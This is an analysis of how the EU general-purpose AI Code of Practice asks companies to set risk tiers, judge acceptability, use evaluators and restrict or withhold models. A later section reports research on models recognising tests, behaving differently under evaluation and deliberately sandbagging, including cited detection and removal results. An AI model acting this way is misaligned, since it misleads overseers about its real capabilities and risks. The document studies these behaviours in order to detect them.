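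The final text requires a signatory to define at least one tier that its model has not reached, and to explain how it uses its tiers to decide what is acceptable. It does not require an unacceptable tier. A signatory can still draw a line as clear as the one in the cyber example, but it can also rely on a more complicated argument about safeguards and probabilities, which outsiders will find harder to check.

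The third draft dropped all the numerical indicators, but this mattered less. The second draft had proposed preliminary compliance indicators that included the percentage of identified risks with an unacceptable tier and the percentage of tiers for which the company had either described safeguards or admitted that none existed. Both had a target of 100%. Commitment 13 itself had no indicator. The two percentages would have shown whether a Framework was complete, but a company could have scored 100% on both and never held back a model. The drafters explained that they removed several of the indicators because companies could meet the number without serving its purpose.

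The final text also requires companies to prepare for stopping in less detail. Under the second and third drafts, a signatory would have explained in advance when it would stop and how it would withdraw a model and move to another. Measure 1.1 of the final text instead requires it to describe its acceptance criteria and, at a high level, the safeguards required at each tier. The acceptance criteria partly replace the old stopping conditions, but customers and the AI Office cannot learn from them how a withdrawal would work. A company that has never planned a withdrawal is also more likely to find reasons to avoid one.

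The provisions on staged release changed in a similar way. The second draft required companies to describe their approach to it, and the third required them to make best efforts to release models in stages as necessary. The final text lists staged access as one example of a possible safeguard.

The drafters gradually dropped the expectation that companies keep reducing a risk after it becomes acceptable. The first draft required companies to describe how they would minimise risk further once it was below the intolerable level. The second listed inadequate mitigation of lesser risks as a ground for not proceeding. Under the third, a company that found its model's risk acceptable still had to consider whether the remaining risk called for more safeguards. Measure 4.2 of the final Code has no such step, and the safety mitigations in Commitment 5 are meant to make the risks acceptable. Finding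 the risks acceptable is now normally enough to proceed, so more depends on how strictly the company defined "acceptable".

The final text constrains a signatory with demanding criteria much more than any of the drafts would have, especially when its tests are inconclusive. But it gives a signatory that wants lenient criteria more freedom than the second draft, which would have required it to name an unacceptable level for every risk and, if possible, put that level on the same scale as its competitors'.

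## Setting the acceptance criteria in advance

A signatory must put its acceptance criteria in its Framework, a company-wide document, before using them to judge a model. Measure 4.1 covers the criteria, and Measure 1.1 lists what else the Framework must contain.

A signatory may settle its criteria only two weeks before launching a model. It must confirm its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that the model is in the systemic-risk class, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. Confirming the Framework means obtaining whatever approvals the signatory's own governance rules require. The signatory then has five business days to give the AI Office access to the unredacted text. The Office should therefore have a new signatory's criteria about a week before launch, which gives it enough time to read them but probably not to get them changed.

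Most model evaluations should take at least 20 business days, so a company that confirms its first Framework two weeks before launch may already have seen many of the results. It could then choose criteria that it knows the model will pass. The problem is smaller for later models because a Framework already exists, although the company can change it.

### Four risks that need tiers

A signatory needs criteria for every systemic risk it identifies. The European Commission's text of the chapter specifies four risks that every signatory must include:

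- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN): the model enables attacks or accidents involving such weapons or materials, for instance by making them much easier to obtain.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
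- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

For these four systemic risks, the signatory must define risk tiers. For any other risk it identifies, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The chapter's examples of other risks to consider include harm to public mental health, discrimination and the concentration of power.

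The chapter does not explain why it treats the four risks differently, but the likely reason is that they grow with what a model can do, which a company can test before release. For example, a company can test whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Harm to public mental health depends much more on how many people use a model and what they use it for, so a scale of capabilities would not measure it well. Harmful manipulation fits this explanation least well of the four, and companies have also had the most trouble writing tiers for it.

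### What the Framework must contain

Each tier must be measurable and defined in terms of the model's capabilities. A signatory may add other metrics, such as the model's propensities (what it tends to do) or risk estimates. At least one tier must be one that the model has not yet reached. Otherwise, a signatory whose model had passed every tier would have no defined point at which to add more safeguards. A signatory therefore has to keep adding tiers as its models improve.

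The signatory decides what follows when a model reaches each tier and must describe this in its Framework, for each risk and for the overall risk. Reaching a tier does not automatically make a model unacceptable. A typical rule would accept a model in a given tier only with certain safeguards in place. The chapter gives no method for combining risks, so a signatory has to decide for itself whether a model that is just within the acceptable limit on each of three risks is acceptable overall.

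The signatory must then justify how its use of the criteria "ensures" that each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. Describing the tiers is not enough. For example, a signatory that plans to rely on a filter that blocks questions about pathogens must explain why the filter would be enough to make a dangerous model acceptable.

The description of the safeguards needed at each tier is the part of the Framework that most directly links the criteria to withholding a model. If a model reaches a tier and the company has not built the safeguards it listed for that tier, the company's own Framework is evidence against launching the model.

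For each risk with tiers, the signatory must estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on forecasts made with other companies, but it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. These forecasts matter for the duty in Measure 4.2 to deal with foreseeable risks before proceeding, because a company that predicted reaching the next tier within three months can hardly argue later that this was unforeseeable.

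The Framework must also disclose any outside influence on decisions to proceed, other than the results of independent evaluations. An example would be a government request to delay a launch.

Finally, the Framework must describe who in the company is responsible for managing systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A signatory is presumed to have allocated them properly if it meets several conditions, including that the executive who monitors the risk process does not also run research or product development. This makes it less likely that the people who most want a launch also decide how strictly to apply the criteria.

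### Tiers that a test can settle

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, wrote the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as a template for companies to adapt. It sets out tiers for three of the four specified risks and pairs each with safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of the Framework that OpenAI wrote for the Code, and also serves as the company's framework under California law. It has three tiers for each of the same three risks.

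| Risk | METR's example tier | OpenAI's highest tier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber offence | Solves, half the time, attack challenges that take a median expert eight hours | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severities in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and executes novel attacks from a high-level goal |
| CBRN | Gives non-experts guidance that significantly improves their chances with chemical or biological weapons able to kill more than 100 people | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
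| Loss of control | Completes, half the time, machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or more than doubles researchers' speed; a separate tier covers sabotage | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and is stealthy enough that monitoring cannot reliably rule out evasion of human control |
| Harmful manipulation | None; a placeholder for the company to fill in | None published |

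METR's cyber tier is an example of a measurable tier. A company can collect attack challenges, time human experts on them, and count how many of the eight-hour challenges its model solves. If the model solves half, the company must treat it as having reached the tier, even if that is inconvenient. The tier also describes the danger the test is meant to detect, which is a model that can carry out damaging attacks for no more than human experts would cost.

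OpenAI's cyber tier describes a danger just as clearly but leaves more to judgment. OpenAI does not specify how many critical systems count as "many" or how well defended they have to be. It says it determines in advance which test scores indicate that a model may have reached a new tier, but the summary does not include those scores. It also says the final decision reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This is sensible in one respect, since a model can do well on a test and still fail at real attacks, but it makes it hard for an outsider to show that OpenAI has put a model in the wrong tier.

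The comparison is less one-sided for biological and chemical weapons. METR had no clear-cut test for these, so it presumes that a model has reached the tier if it performs about as well on relevant benchmarks as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The developers of those models had decided, as a precaution, that the models might have reached a similar threshold. This criterion is easy to measure and to compare across companies, but it relies on other companies' uncertain judgments.

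Unlike METR's, OpenAI's middle tier for this risk is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. A fixed baseline is important because a company that compared each new model with whatever was already available could find at every release that the model added only a little.

Neither document has a tier for radiological or nuclear weapons, although both are part of the specified risk. METR leaves them out because it expects that radiological weapons would cause relatively few deaths and that nuclear material will remain extremely hard to get, whatever a model can explain. OpenAI also points to the physical barriers, and says it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Measure 4.1 probably permits this, because the chapter treats CBRN as a single risk and lets a signatory explain why its tiers are appropriate.

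The lack of tiers for harmful manipulation is harder to defend. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. OpenAI may be right, but the chapter lists monitoring as a way to mitigate a risk and still requires a tier for measuring it. The exception for risks that do not suit tiers expressly excludes the four specified risks, which include manipulation. If OpenAI's full Framework has no manipulation tier either, it does not comply with Measure 4.1. METR at least uses a placeholder to tell companies that they should define a measurable tier, though it does not offer one. Hugging Face complained about the third draft that nobody had an established way to measure this risk, and that complaint still seems partly valid.

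### Safeguards to match

METR's template is also more specific about what a company must do at each tier. Before developing a model that reaches the cyber tier, the company must have security at the third of RAND's five levels, enough to stop most malicious attackers from stealing the model. Before releasing it, the company must verify the identity of anyone who wants to use its advanced attack capabilities, and can route everyone else to a weaker model. For the biological and chemical tier, the company must check that testers cannot find a universal jailbreak (a single technique that gets past all the safeguards) in thousands of hours of adversarial testing, and it must not release the model's weights openly.

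A company that adopted these rules would know in advance what could stop a launch. If testers found a universal jailbreak after 500 hours, the company would have to fix it before release or change its Framework. OpenAI's summary is much less definite. It commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels, but does not define those levels or list the safeguards for each tier. Its figures of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage help define which harms count as severe, but not how likely such a harm can be before OpenAI considers a model too risky.

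The summary also contains no forecasts and no method for judging overall risk. OpenAI says it may ask independent experts for opinions on a proposed deployment, but does not say whether governments have any part in the decision. These omissions do not prove that the full Framework is deficient, because Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish only a summary, and only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. They can remove sensitive commercial information and details whose publication would weaken their safeguards. Forecasts and a list of planned safeguards could arguably fall under these exceptions. Keeping an acceptable level of risk secret is harder to justify, since knowing it would not help anyone misuse a model.

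Detailed criteria can still be inadequate. In the August 2025 version of its template, METR warned that the safeguards might not be sufficient for their tiers. In the November revision, it stated that it did not believe the template was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels. A signatory that copied the template word for word would have several well-defined tiers but would struggle to justify them as Measure 4.1 requires.

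### The objection that each company draws its own line

Measure 4.1 lets each company decide how much risk it may impose on everyone else, and commercial pressure gives companies a reason to set lenient criteria. CSET raised this concern about industry practice before the Code, when almost no company had defined its acceptable level of risk. Requiring companies to write down their criteria is an improvement, but the criteria can still be lenient.

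The AI Office also has trouble comparing one company's criteria with another's. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (2026) argues that the Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over. Some of the most important choices, such as when to stop testing, do not appear as choices in companies' disclosures. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, says that evaluations of biological risks are hard to compare because companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. The Office may therefore be unable to tell which of two companies has the more lenient criteria.

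One reply is that the company has to justify its criteria. This duty would be empty if "acceptable" in Measure 4.1 just meant "passes the company's criteria", because any criteria would then make the risks acceptable. EU law generally prefers interpretations that give a provision some practical effect, a principle that the European Commission's analysis of Commitment 8 also takes into account. "Acceptable" must therefore have some meaning apart from the company's own criteria, and the AI Office can reject a justification that fails to meet it. However, the chapter does not define that meaning. The Office could confidently reject a company's justification for accepting a one in ten chance of a pandemic, but it would have much less basis for rejecting one in ten thousand.

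Another reply relies on Commitment 1, which requires a state-of-the-art Framework. The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, going beyond what providers already accept as best practice. If most companies adopted measurable cyber tiers, a company that kept a vague one would fall behind the standard and have to update its Framework. This argument works well for methods but less well for how much risk to tolerate, which is a value judgment and has no forefront of research in the same sense. The standard also depends on what the rest of the field does, so it would do little if every company were lenient.

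Both replies depend mainly on the AI Office's review. The Office sees the unredacted Framework and can ask the signatory why it chose a particular method. The Commission can also demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. But a signatory can use its Framework without the Office's prior approval, and the Code provides no common scale for comparing criteria.

These replies largely answer the objection when a company's criteria are missing, vague or unexplained. They are much weaker when a company states a clear limit and argues for it competently, but tolerates more risk than most people would. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. This would be useful because unusually lenient companies would be easier to spot, but they could still keep their limits.

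### Loosening the criteria before a release

Measure 1.3 requires signatories to keep their Frameworks up to date and to assess them at least every 12 months, counting from when they place the model on the market. They must carry out an assessment sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the Framework or their adherence to it. Examples include a serious incident, a safeguard that has become less effective and a model whose capabilities have materially changed. In each assessment, the signatory must record any failures to follow the Framework and the reasons for them, and plan remedies if it risks further failures.

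The examples all concern dangers that have grown or come to light, so they mostly point towards tighter criteria. But the measure does not forbid looser ones, so CSET overstated the protection when it argued that defining criteria in advance prevents companies from adjusting their tolerance flexibly before a deployment decision.

Suppose a company's tests show that its new model has reached a tier for which the company has not finished the safeguards. Instead of waiting, the company redefines the tier so that the model falls below it. It would need its usual internal approvals, and it would have to add a changelog explaining how and why the Framework had changed, even if the only reason was the model's test results. It would also have to justify the new criteria under Measure 4.1 and give the AI Office the revised text within five business days of approving it.

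The company would probably also have to wait two weeks, but this is less clear. Measure 1.1 ties the two-week deadline to placing "the model" on the market, alongside a notification that providers make for each model, which suggests that the deadline applies again to each new model. A deadline that applied only once would also do little to stop companies from changing their criteria at the last minute, which is presumably a large part of its purpose. However, the deadline is in the measure on creating a Framework, and the measure on updating one has no equivalent. A company could therefore argue that it may approve looser criteria the day before a launch, in which case the AI Office might not see them until the model was already on sale.

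OpenAI's legal team oversees changes, and material ones go to the board of its Irish subsidiary and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board for oversight. OpenAI then publishes a changelog within 30 days of the update. If it loosened a tier and launched a model two weeks later, the AI Office would learn of the change about a week before the launch, but the public might not learn of it until about two weeks after the launch.

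A company can legitimately loosen its criteria in some cases. METR's template, for example, lets a company drop the presumption that a model has reached the biological and chemical tier if new evidence suggests it has not, such as a laboratory study of how much such models help people. The company is much more credible if it specified in advance what evidence would change its mind than if it finds that evidence in the week of a launch.

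A company can also include a "marginal-risk" clause in its Framework, which lets it loosen its approach to safety if competitors release increasingly capable but potentially unsafe models. The usual argument for these clauses is that holding back one model achieves little when a similar one is already available. Signatories discussed the clauses with the AI Office on 17 July 2026, according to *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. The Office said that companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

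So the Office tolerates such clauses, though with limits that the Code does not specify. It could reasonably have been stricter, because the duty in Measure 4.1 concerns the risks from the signatory's own model, and a rival's unsafe release does not make that model safer. At most, the model adds less to the total risk. A signatory relying on the clause should have to show that this added risk is acceptable, and losing customers to the rival is not evidence that it is.

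## Judging whether a model's risk is acceptable

Once a signatory has set its criteria, it has to assess each model's risk and decide whether that risk is acceptable. Commitments 2 and 3 of the chapter cover the evidence, Appendix 3 sets the standard for the tests, and Measure 4.1 covers the decision.

### From a list of risks to an estimate

The signatory begins by listing the risks its model could pose, under broad headings such as public health and fundamental rights. It considers past incidents, what it knows about similar models and any relevant information from the AI Office, then identifies the systemic risks. The four specified risks are always included.

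For each risk, the signatory writes scenarios of how the harm could come about. A cyber offence scenario might describe a criminal gang using the model to find flaws in hospital software and lock staff out of patient records. Measure 2.2 lets the signatory decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, but the scenarios affect everything that follows. Testers have to match the skills of the attackers in the scenarios, so a company that describes only amateurs will test only for what amateurs could do.

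The signatory then gathers evidence. Some of it is not about the model, such as research literature, incident databases and expert interviews. The rest comes from evaluating the model, with methods ranging from sets of questions to human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Some testing must be open-ended so that testers can find abilities nobody predicted. Under Appendix 3.1, the results must be accurate in the test setting, be a good guide to what the model does outside it, and stay consistent when other people repeat the test.

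Next comes risk modelling, which traces how a model's abilities could lead to actual harm. In the hospital scenario, the signatory would ask how many gangs might try, which step currently stops most of them, and how often the model would get them past it. The signatory then estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimates can be ranges in percentages and euros, but Measure 3.4 also accepts descriptions such as "unlikely" with "high" impact.

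These estimates do not directly match the criteria most companies use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that developers mostly define acceptable risk through capability thresholds, as proxies for the likelihood and severity of harm. A company can therefore estimate a risk as Measure 3.4 requires and still base its decision on a test score, although Measure 4.1 requires it to take the estimate into account. Some companies have nothing to compare an estimate with. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 0% for quantifying its risk tolerance, because its only standard was whether a capability could cause "severe public safety risks".

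### Drawing out what a model can do

A model that fails a hacking task on its first attempt may succeed with better tools, more attempts or some extra training. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for bringing out a model's full ability. Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what the attackers in the scenarios could manage. If a scenario involves a group that can fine-tune the model (train it further on the group's own data), the testers must fine-tune it too. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives examples of current practice, such as setting flexible limits on how much text a model may generate in cyber tests and basing results on five attempts in CBRN tests.

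Tests must also reflect how customers will use the model, including through product integrations the signatory is only considering. However, GovAI found that companies' biological evaluations focus on standard public release and less consistently cover trusted access programmes, which give selected users capabilities that others cannot get.

The evaluation team needs technical skill, knowledge of the risk, enough computing power, and engineers who can fix bugs that lower scores. It must also have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards, because a model's refusals can hide its capabilities. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for designing, debugging, running and analysing the tests. This is an example, not a fixed minimum, so a company could defend a shorter period for a test it has run many times, while a new kind of test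 may take longer.

If the signatory's decision relies on safeguards, the team must also test how well they withstand attacks. Under Appendix 3.3, the more the decision depends on a particular safeguard, the more thorough the test must be. A company that judges its model acceptable only because a filter blocks questions about pathogens should therefore try hard to get past that filter.

### Outside evaluators

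Independent external evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. They need expertise in the risk, experience with model evaluations and proper information security. The signatory must give them adequate access, information and time by the same standards it applies to its own teams, so the 20 business days are a guide for them too. Outside evaluators have often had limited access and little time, which makes it easier to miss a danger.

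One exception covers a signatory that cannot find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. The European think tank interface had proposed a very similar rule in its *Position Statement*, which recommended outside assessment by default, with an exemption only after a failed four-week search. A signatory that relies on the Code's exception must account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk, which should normally mean a wider safety margin. A company that keeps a call open for 20 business days and then allows another 20 for testing must start at least eight weeks before launch.

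The chapter defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory. It is unclear how this applies to an organisation that earns much of its income from the companies it tests. The AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October 2026. Experts from 19 organisations discussed the proposal in July and made several suggestions about the criteria for financial and management independence. The Office describes the report as its current view, which may change.

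The Office is also looking at a more intensive arrangement, in which outside evaluators work within a company for an extended period with employee-like access to its models, staff and documents. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (November 2026) announces a January 2027 workshop on these "embedded evaluations". Its open questions include how long evaluators should stay and on what grounds a company may redact or delay their reports.

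Even the best evaluators only advise the signatory, which can disagree with them and proceed. But it must tell the AI Office in its Model Report whether and how their input informed its decision.

### Models similar to one already accepted

The other exception to external evaluation is for a "similarly safe or safer" model. Under Appendix 2, the signatory compares its new model with a "safe reference model", one risk at a time. The new model qualifies for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

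- The signatory does not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario for the risk.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The signatory may disregard negligible errors, and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- The signatory knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

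This makes sense for, say, a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested, because repeating the external evaluation would be expensive and would probably reveal little.

The choice of reference model is more questionable. The model must either have passed the full assessment or have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025. The second route admits models that nobody assessed under the Code. Claude Opus 4, for example, is old enough to qualify, although Anthropic treated it as a model that might have reached a dangerous level of biological capability. The signatory must have no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable, so the exemption depends heavily on how honestly the signatory applies that condition. The signatory must also know the reference model in detail, which rules out most competitors' closed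 models.

Small increases in risk could also add up. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that when developers measure added risk against a shifting baseline, the absolute level can rise without anyone noticing. If each new model can be slightly more capable than its reference model and then serve as the reference for the next, the fifth could be considerably more dangerous than the first. Appendix 2 may allow such chains, depending on whether a model that used the exemption has still "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process". A company could argue that it has, since the exemption is part of the process. It would be safer to compare each model with the last one that outsiders tested.

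### The safety margin

When a signatory applies its criteria, it must include a safety margin for three kinds of uncertainty. First, the source of the risk may grow after the assessment, for instance because users find better ways to prompt the model. Second, the assessment may be wrong. The European Commission's text mentions under-elicitation, where testers fail to draw out a model's full ability, and the accuracy of similar assessments in the past. Third, safeguards may fail because someone bypasses them or switches them off, or because the model undermines them.

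Measure 4.1 requires the margin to be "appropriate for the systemic risk", but does not specify its size or require it to be a number. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low". It explained that it had become less certain after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. Under Measure 4.1, a company can likewise treat a risk as higher when it has less reason to trust its own evidence.

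### An invented example

The company and all the numbers in this example are invented. The company's cyber tier, like METR's, begins when a model solves 50% of the eight-hour attack challenges. The company's new model solves 38 out of 100.

The company expects new tools to add about five percentage points over the next six months. It allows another five for under-elicitation, because outside testers usually got scores about that much higher from its earlier models. Finally, it allows for chance, since a different set of 100 challenges would have given a different score. The standard error, a measure of this variation, is √(0.38 × 0.62 / 100), or about five points.

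| | Full margin | Smaller margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measured score | 38% | 38% |
| Later capability gains | +5 | +5 |
| Under-elicitation | +5 | +5 |
| Chance variation | +5 | Left out |
| Score with margin | 53% | 48% |
| Has the model reached the 50% tier? | Yes | No |

With the full margin, the company must treat the model as having reached the tier. Under its Framework, such a model is acceptable only if attackers get past the safeguards in at most 5% of attempts. The company's red team, testers who play the attackers, succeeds in 2% of attempts. With earlier models, the success rate doubled in the months after release as people shared techniques, so the company doubles the figure to 4%. This is within the 5% limit, so the model is acceptable and the company can proceed.

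If the red team had succeeded in 3% of attempts, the adjusted figure would have been 6% and the safeguards would not have made the model acceptable. The company would have had to improve the safeguards and reassess the model before launch.

With the smaller margin, the same model would go on sale, because its score would be below the tier and the 5% limit on successful attacks would not apply. The test results are also the same, so the only difference is whether the company allowed for chance.

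The company could also get under the threshold by combining the three allowances differently. Statisticians often combine independent errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. This gives √(5² + 5² + 5²), or about 8.7 points, for an adjusted score of about 47%. That method suits errors that are as likely to be too high as too low, but better tools and better elicitation nearly always raise a score, so adding their allowances in full is easier to defend. Measure 4.1 does not prescribe either method, so a company that chooses one only after seeing the 38% score is in effect choosing whether its model passes.

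### Who decides

The chapter never names the person who makes the acceptance determination. The nearest guidance is the four-way division of responsibility under Commitment 8.

In the arrangement that is presumed sufficient under Measure 8.1, the executives who own the risk also run the business activities that create it, such as the head of research or the head of product. A separate executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the process and conducts risk assessments. A board committee or another suitable independent body oversees all of these executives. Someone else, such as the head of internal audit, checks whether the process is adequate and reports to the board or an equivalent body. Small and medium-sized companies can use a simpler version.

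The separation between the head of product and the risk officer is incomplete. Owning the risk includes managing the assessment process, and the glossary defines systemic risk assessment to include deciding whether the risk is acceptable. That decision could therefore easily fall to the head of product, who has the most to gain from a launch. The risk officer conducts the assessments, which is a reason to give that person the decision instead, but the chapter does not give the risk officer a veto. A company that wants a real separation could require both executives to agree and send any disagreement to the board committee.

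Formal roles also achieve little without resources and a supportive culture. Measure 8.2 requires management to oversee the allocation of enough staff, money, information and computing power, and Measure 8.3 requires a healthy risk culture. Signs of one include staff who openly challenge decisions and whose incentives do not reward excessive risk-taking. A risk officer whose bonus depends on launching by a certain date, for example, is less independent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly notes that leaders' commitment and incentive structures often affect how risk policies operate in practice.

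### How the judgement goes wrong

Mistakes can enter at every step, and most of them make a model look safer than it is.

| What goes wrong | Signs |
| --- | --- |
| The scenarios omit a realistic danger | Open-ended tests or early users reveal uses that fit none of the scenarios |
| Testers fail to draw out full ability | Outsiders get much better results with more attempts, better tools or fine-tuning |
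| The red team attacks the safeguards too gently | It runs out of time before it runs out of ideas, or users find ways past them soon after release |
| The company fits the margin to the result | It changes its method after seeing the scores, or adjusted scores keep landing just under the threshold |
| The model recognises the test and behaves better | Its reasoning mentions a test, or its behaviour changes when testers make the setting more realistic |
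| The model deliberately underperforms | It scores worse than random guessing, or a little training produces a sudden jump |

The chapter's definition of "deception" covers the last two, with the example of a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms. Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise such deception.

There is good evidence that models can recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and agent tasks and asked which came from evaluations and which from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company scored highest, so the problem is probably growing.

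That experiment measured how well models can recognise a test when asked. Models also mention unprompted that they are being tested, at rates that vary widely between tests. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a figure of about 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment evaluation. Anthropic reported a significantly higher rate for Claude Sonnet 5 than for its earlier models. A low rate is only weakly reassuring, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

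It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark that includes models controlling robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of the others. If the suspicion caused the difference, tests would seriously understate the danger in real use. But the suspicious episodes may have differed in other ways, and *SayDo* found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the model suspected a test and considered refusing to pour a liquid, but poured it after deciding that the testers probably wanted it to.

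Other results are similarly mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which manipulating models' awareness of being tested changed their safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the effect varied between models. It also cites a study of open-weight reasoning models in which adding or removing written suspicions of being tested had little or no effect on their answers.

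A signatory therefore cannot apply a standard correction for test recognition. It can measure how recognisable its tests are and report that alongside the results, as Li and colleagues recommend. Where recognition is common, it should widen its margin, especially for loss of control, because tests for that risk often depend on what a model tends to do. *The Evaluation Differential* argues that developers should also narrow their claims when a model behaves differently in tests and in deployment. A developer might then be able to say only that its model did not sabotage work in settings the model could recognise as tests.

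Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is a bigger problem for capability tiers because it lowers the score that a company compares with its threshold. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained several models, some of which sandbagged, and a second team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. The first team was actively trying to fool the second, so a model that had learned to sandbag by accident might be easier to catch.

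Some signs of sandbagging, such as below-chance scores, are also unreliable. On a test with four options per question, random guessing gives about 25%, so a model that scores far below that is probably identifying the right answers and avoiding them. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models instructed to underperform tended to favour one answer position instead, which doesn't necessarily push the score below chance.

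Taylor and colleagues were more successful at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. After training on a single correct example of the test task, every sandbagging model recovered its full performance. Some models that were not sandbagging also improved, so a higher score does not prove that a model was sandbagging. This hardly matters for an acceptance determination, because the signatory needs to know what the model can do, and the higher score is the better guide to that. Sandbagging may have been unusually easy to remove from the models in this experiment, but the training requires few resources, and Appendix 3.2 already lists fine-tuning as an example of elicitation. A signatory that omits this training should have a good reason or use a wider safety margin.

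## Choosing between withholding, restricting, withdrawing and recalling

When a signatory cannot determine that a model's risks are acceptable, it has to decide how far to limit the model's availability. The choice depends mostly on who could cause the harm and how much control the signatory still has over the model. New terms of use may be enough if the harm would come from careless customers, but they will not stop criminals. Even a recall achieves little once people outside the signatory's control have their own copies.

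### Keeping a model off the market

Withholding a model makes sense when the signatory has no reliable safeguard against a harm and could not undo it after release. Under the European Commission's text of the chapter, signatories identifying risks consider whether a harm could outpace mitigations, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a few people could cause it. A model that could guide someone through making a pandemic pathogen is worrying on all three counts, and withdrawing it a week after one user succeeded would not help.

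The company loses the revenue from a model it has already paid to train, and the public loses the model's benefits. With cyber capabilities, that loss can make people less safe, because a model that finds software flaws helps defenders fix them as well as helping attackers exploit them.

Someone could steal an unreleased model, so under Commitment 6 the signatory must keep protecting the model until its weights (the trained parameters) are securely deleted or published. The only exemption is for a model less capable than one that anyone can already download.

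Holding back one model also does not stop other companies from building similar ones. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, made this point to a European Parliament committee in May 2026. Sioli was discussing Anthropic's Claude Mythos and expected other models to become similarly capable soon. In such cases, withholding mainly gains time, which is most useful if defenders can prepare in the meantime.

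### Licences and usage restrictions

The mildest response is to restrict what customers may do with the model. For example, a signatory could forbid them to connect it to the controls of a power grid. The chapter lists access to critical infrastructure and inappropriate use among the possible sources of systemic risk. Contract terms can deal with both when the customers are identifiable businesses that want to keep their access and avoid lawsuits.

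New terms of use take little effort to introduce and leave most customers unaffected, but the signatory needs a way to notice breaches. Measure 3.5 lists collecting information about breaches as an example of monitoring. If the model runs on the signatory's own servers, the signatory can then close the offender's account. A filter that blocks forbidden requests is stronger because it does not depend on the user's cooperation, but the chapter classes it as a safety mitigation.

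### Access for vetted users

Vetted access keeps a dangerous capability available to people with a good reason to use it. It suits cyber offence risks well because many of the defenders who most need the model, such as companies that make operating systems, are easy to identify. It is much less useful against loss of control, because vetting users does not make the model itself more trustworthy.

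Staged access is both a restriction under Measure 4.2 and a safety mitigation under Measure 5.1, so a signatory can use it to take the first two steps of Measure 4.2 at once. The signatory must still take the third step, a new assessment, and show that the risks are acceptable when only vetted users have the model. It can then widen access gradually as monitoring results come in, which Measure 5.1 also lists as an example.

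Because the vetting is a mitigation, it must also be robust under adversarial pressure. The signatory has to consider applicants who lie about their identity and people who steal a customer's login, and it must describe the limitations of its vetting in the Model Report.

A signatory can also plan from the start to release a model only to vetted users, take the vetting into account in its assessment, and find the model acceptable in that form. A limited release is therefore not evidence that a company found its model's risks unacceptable.

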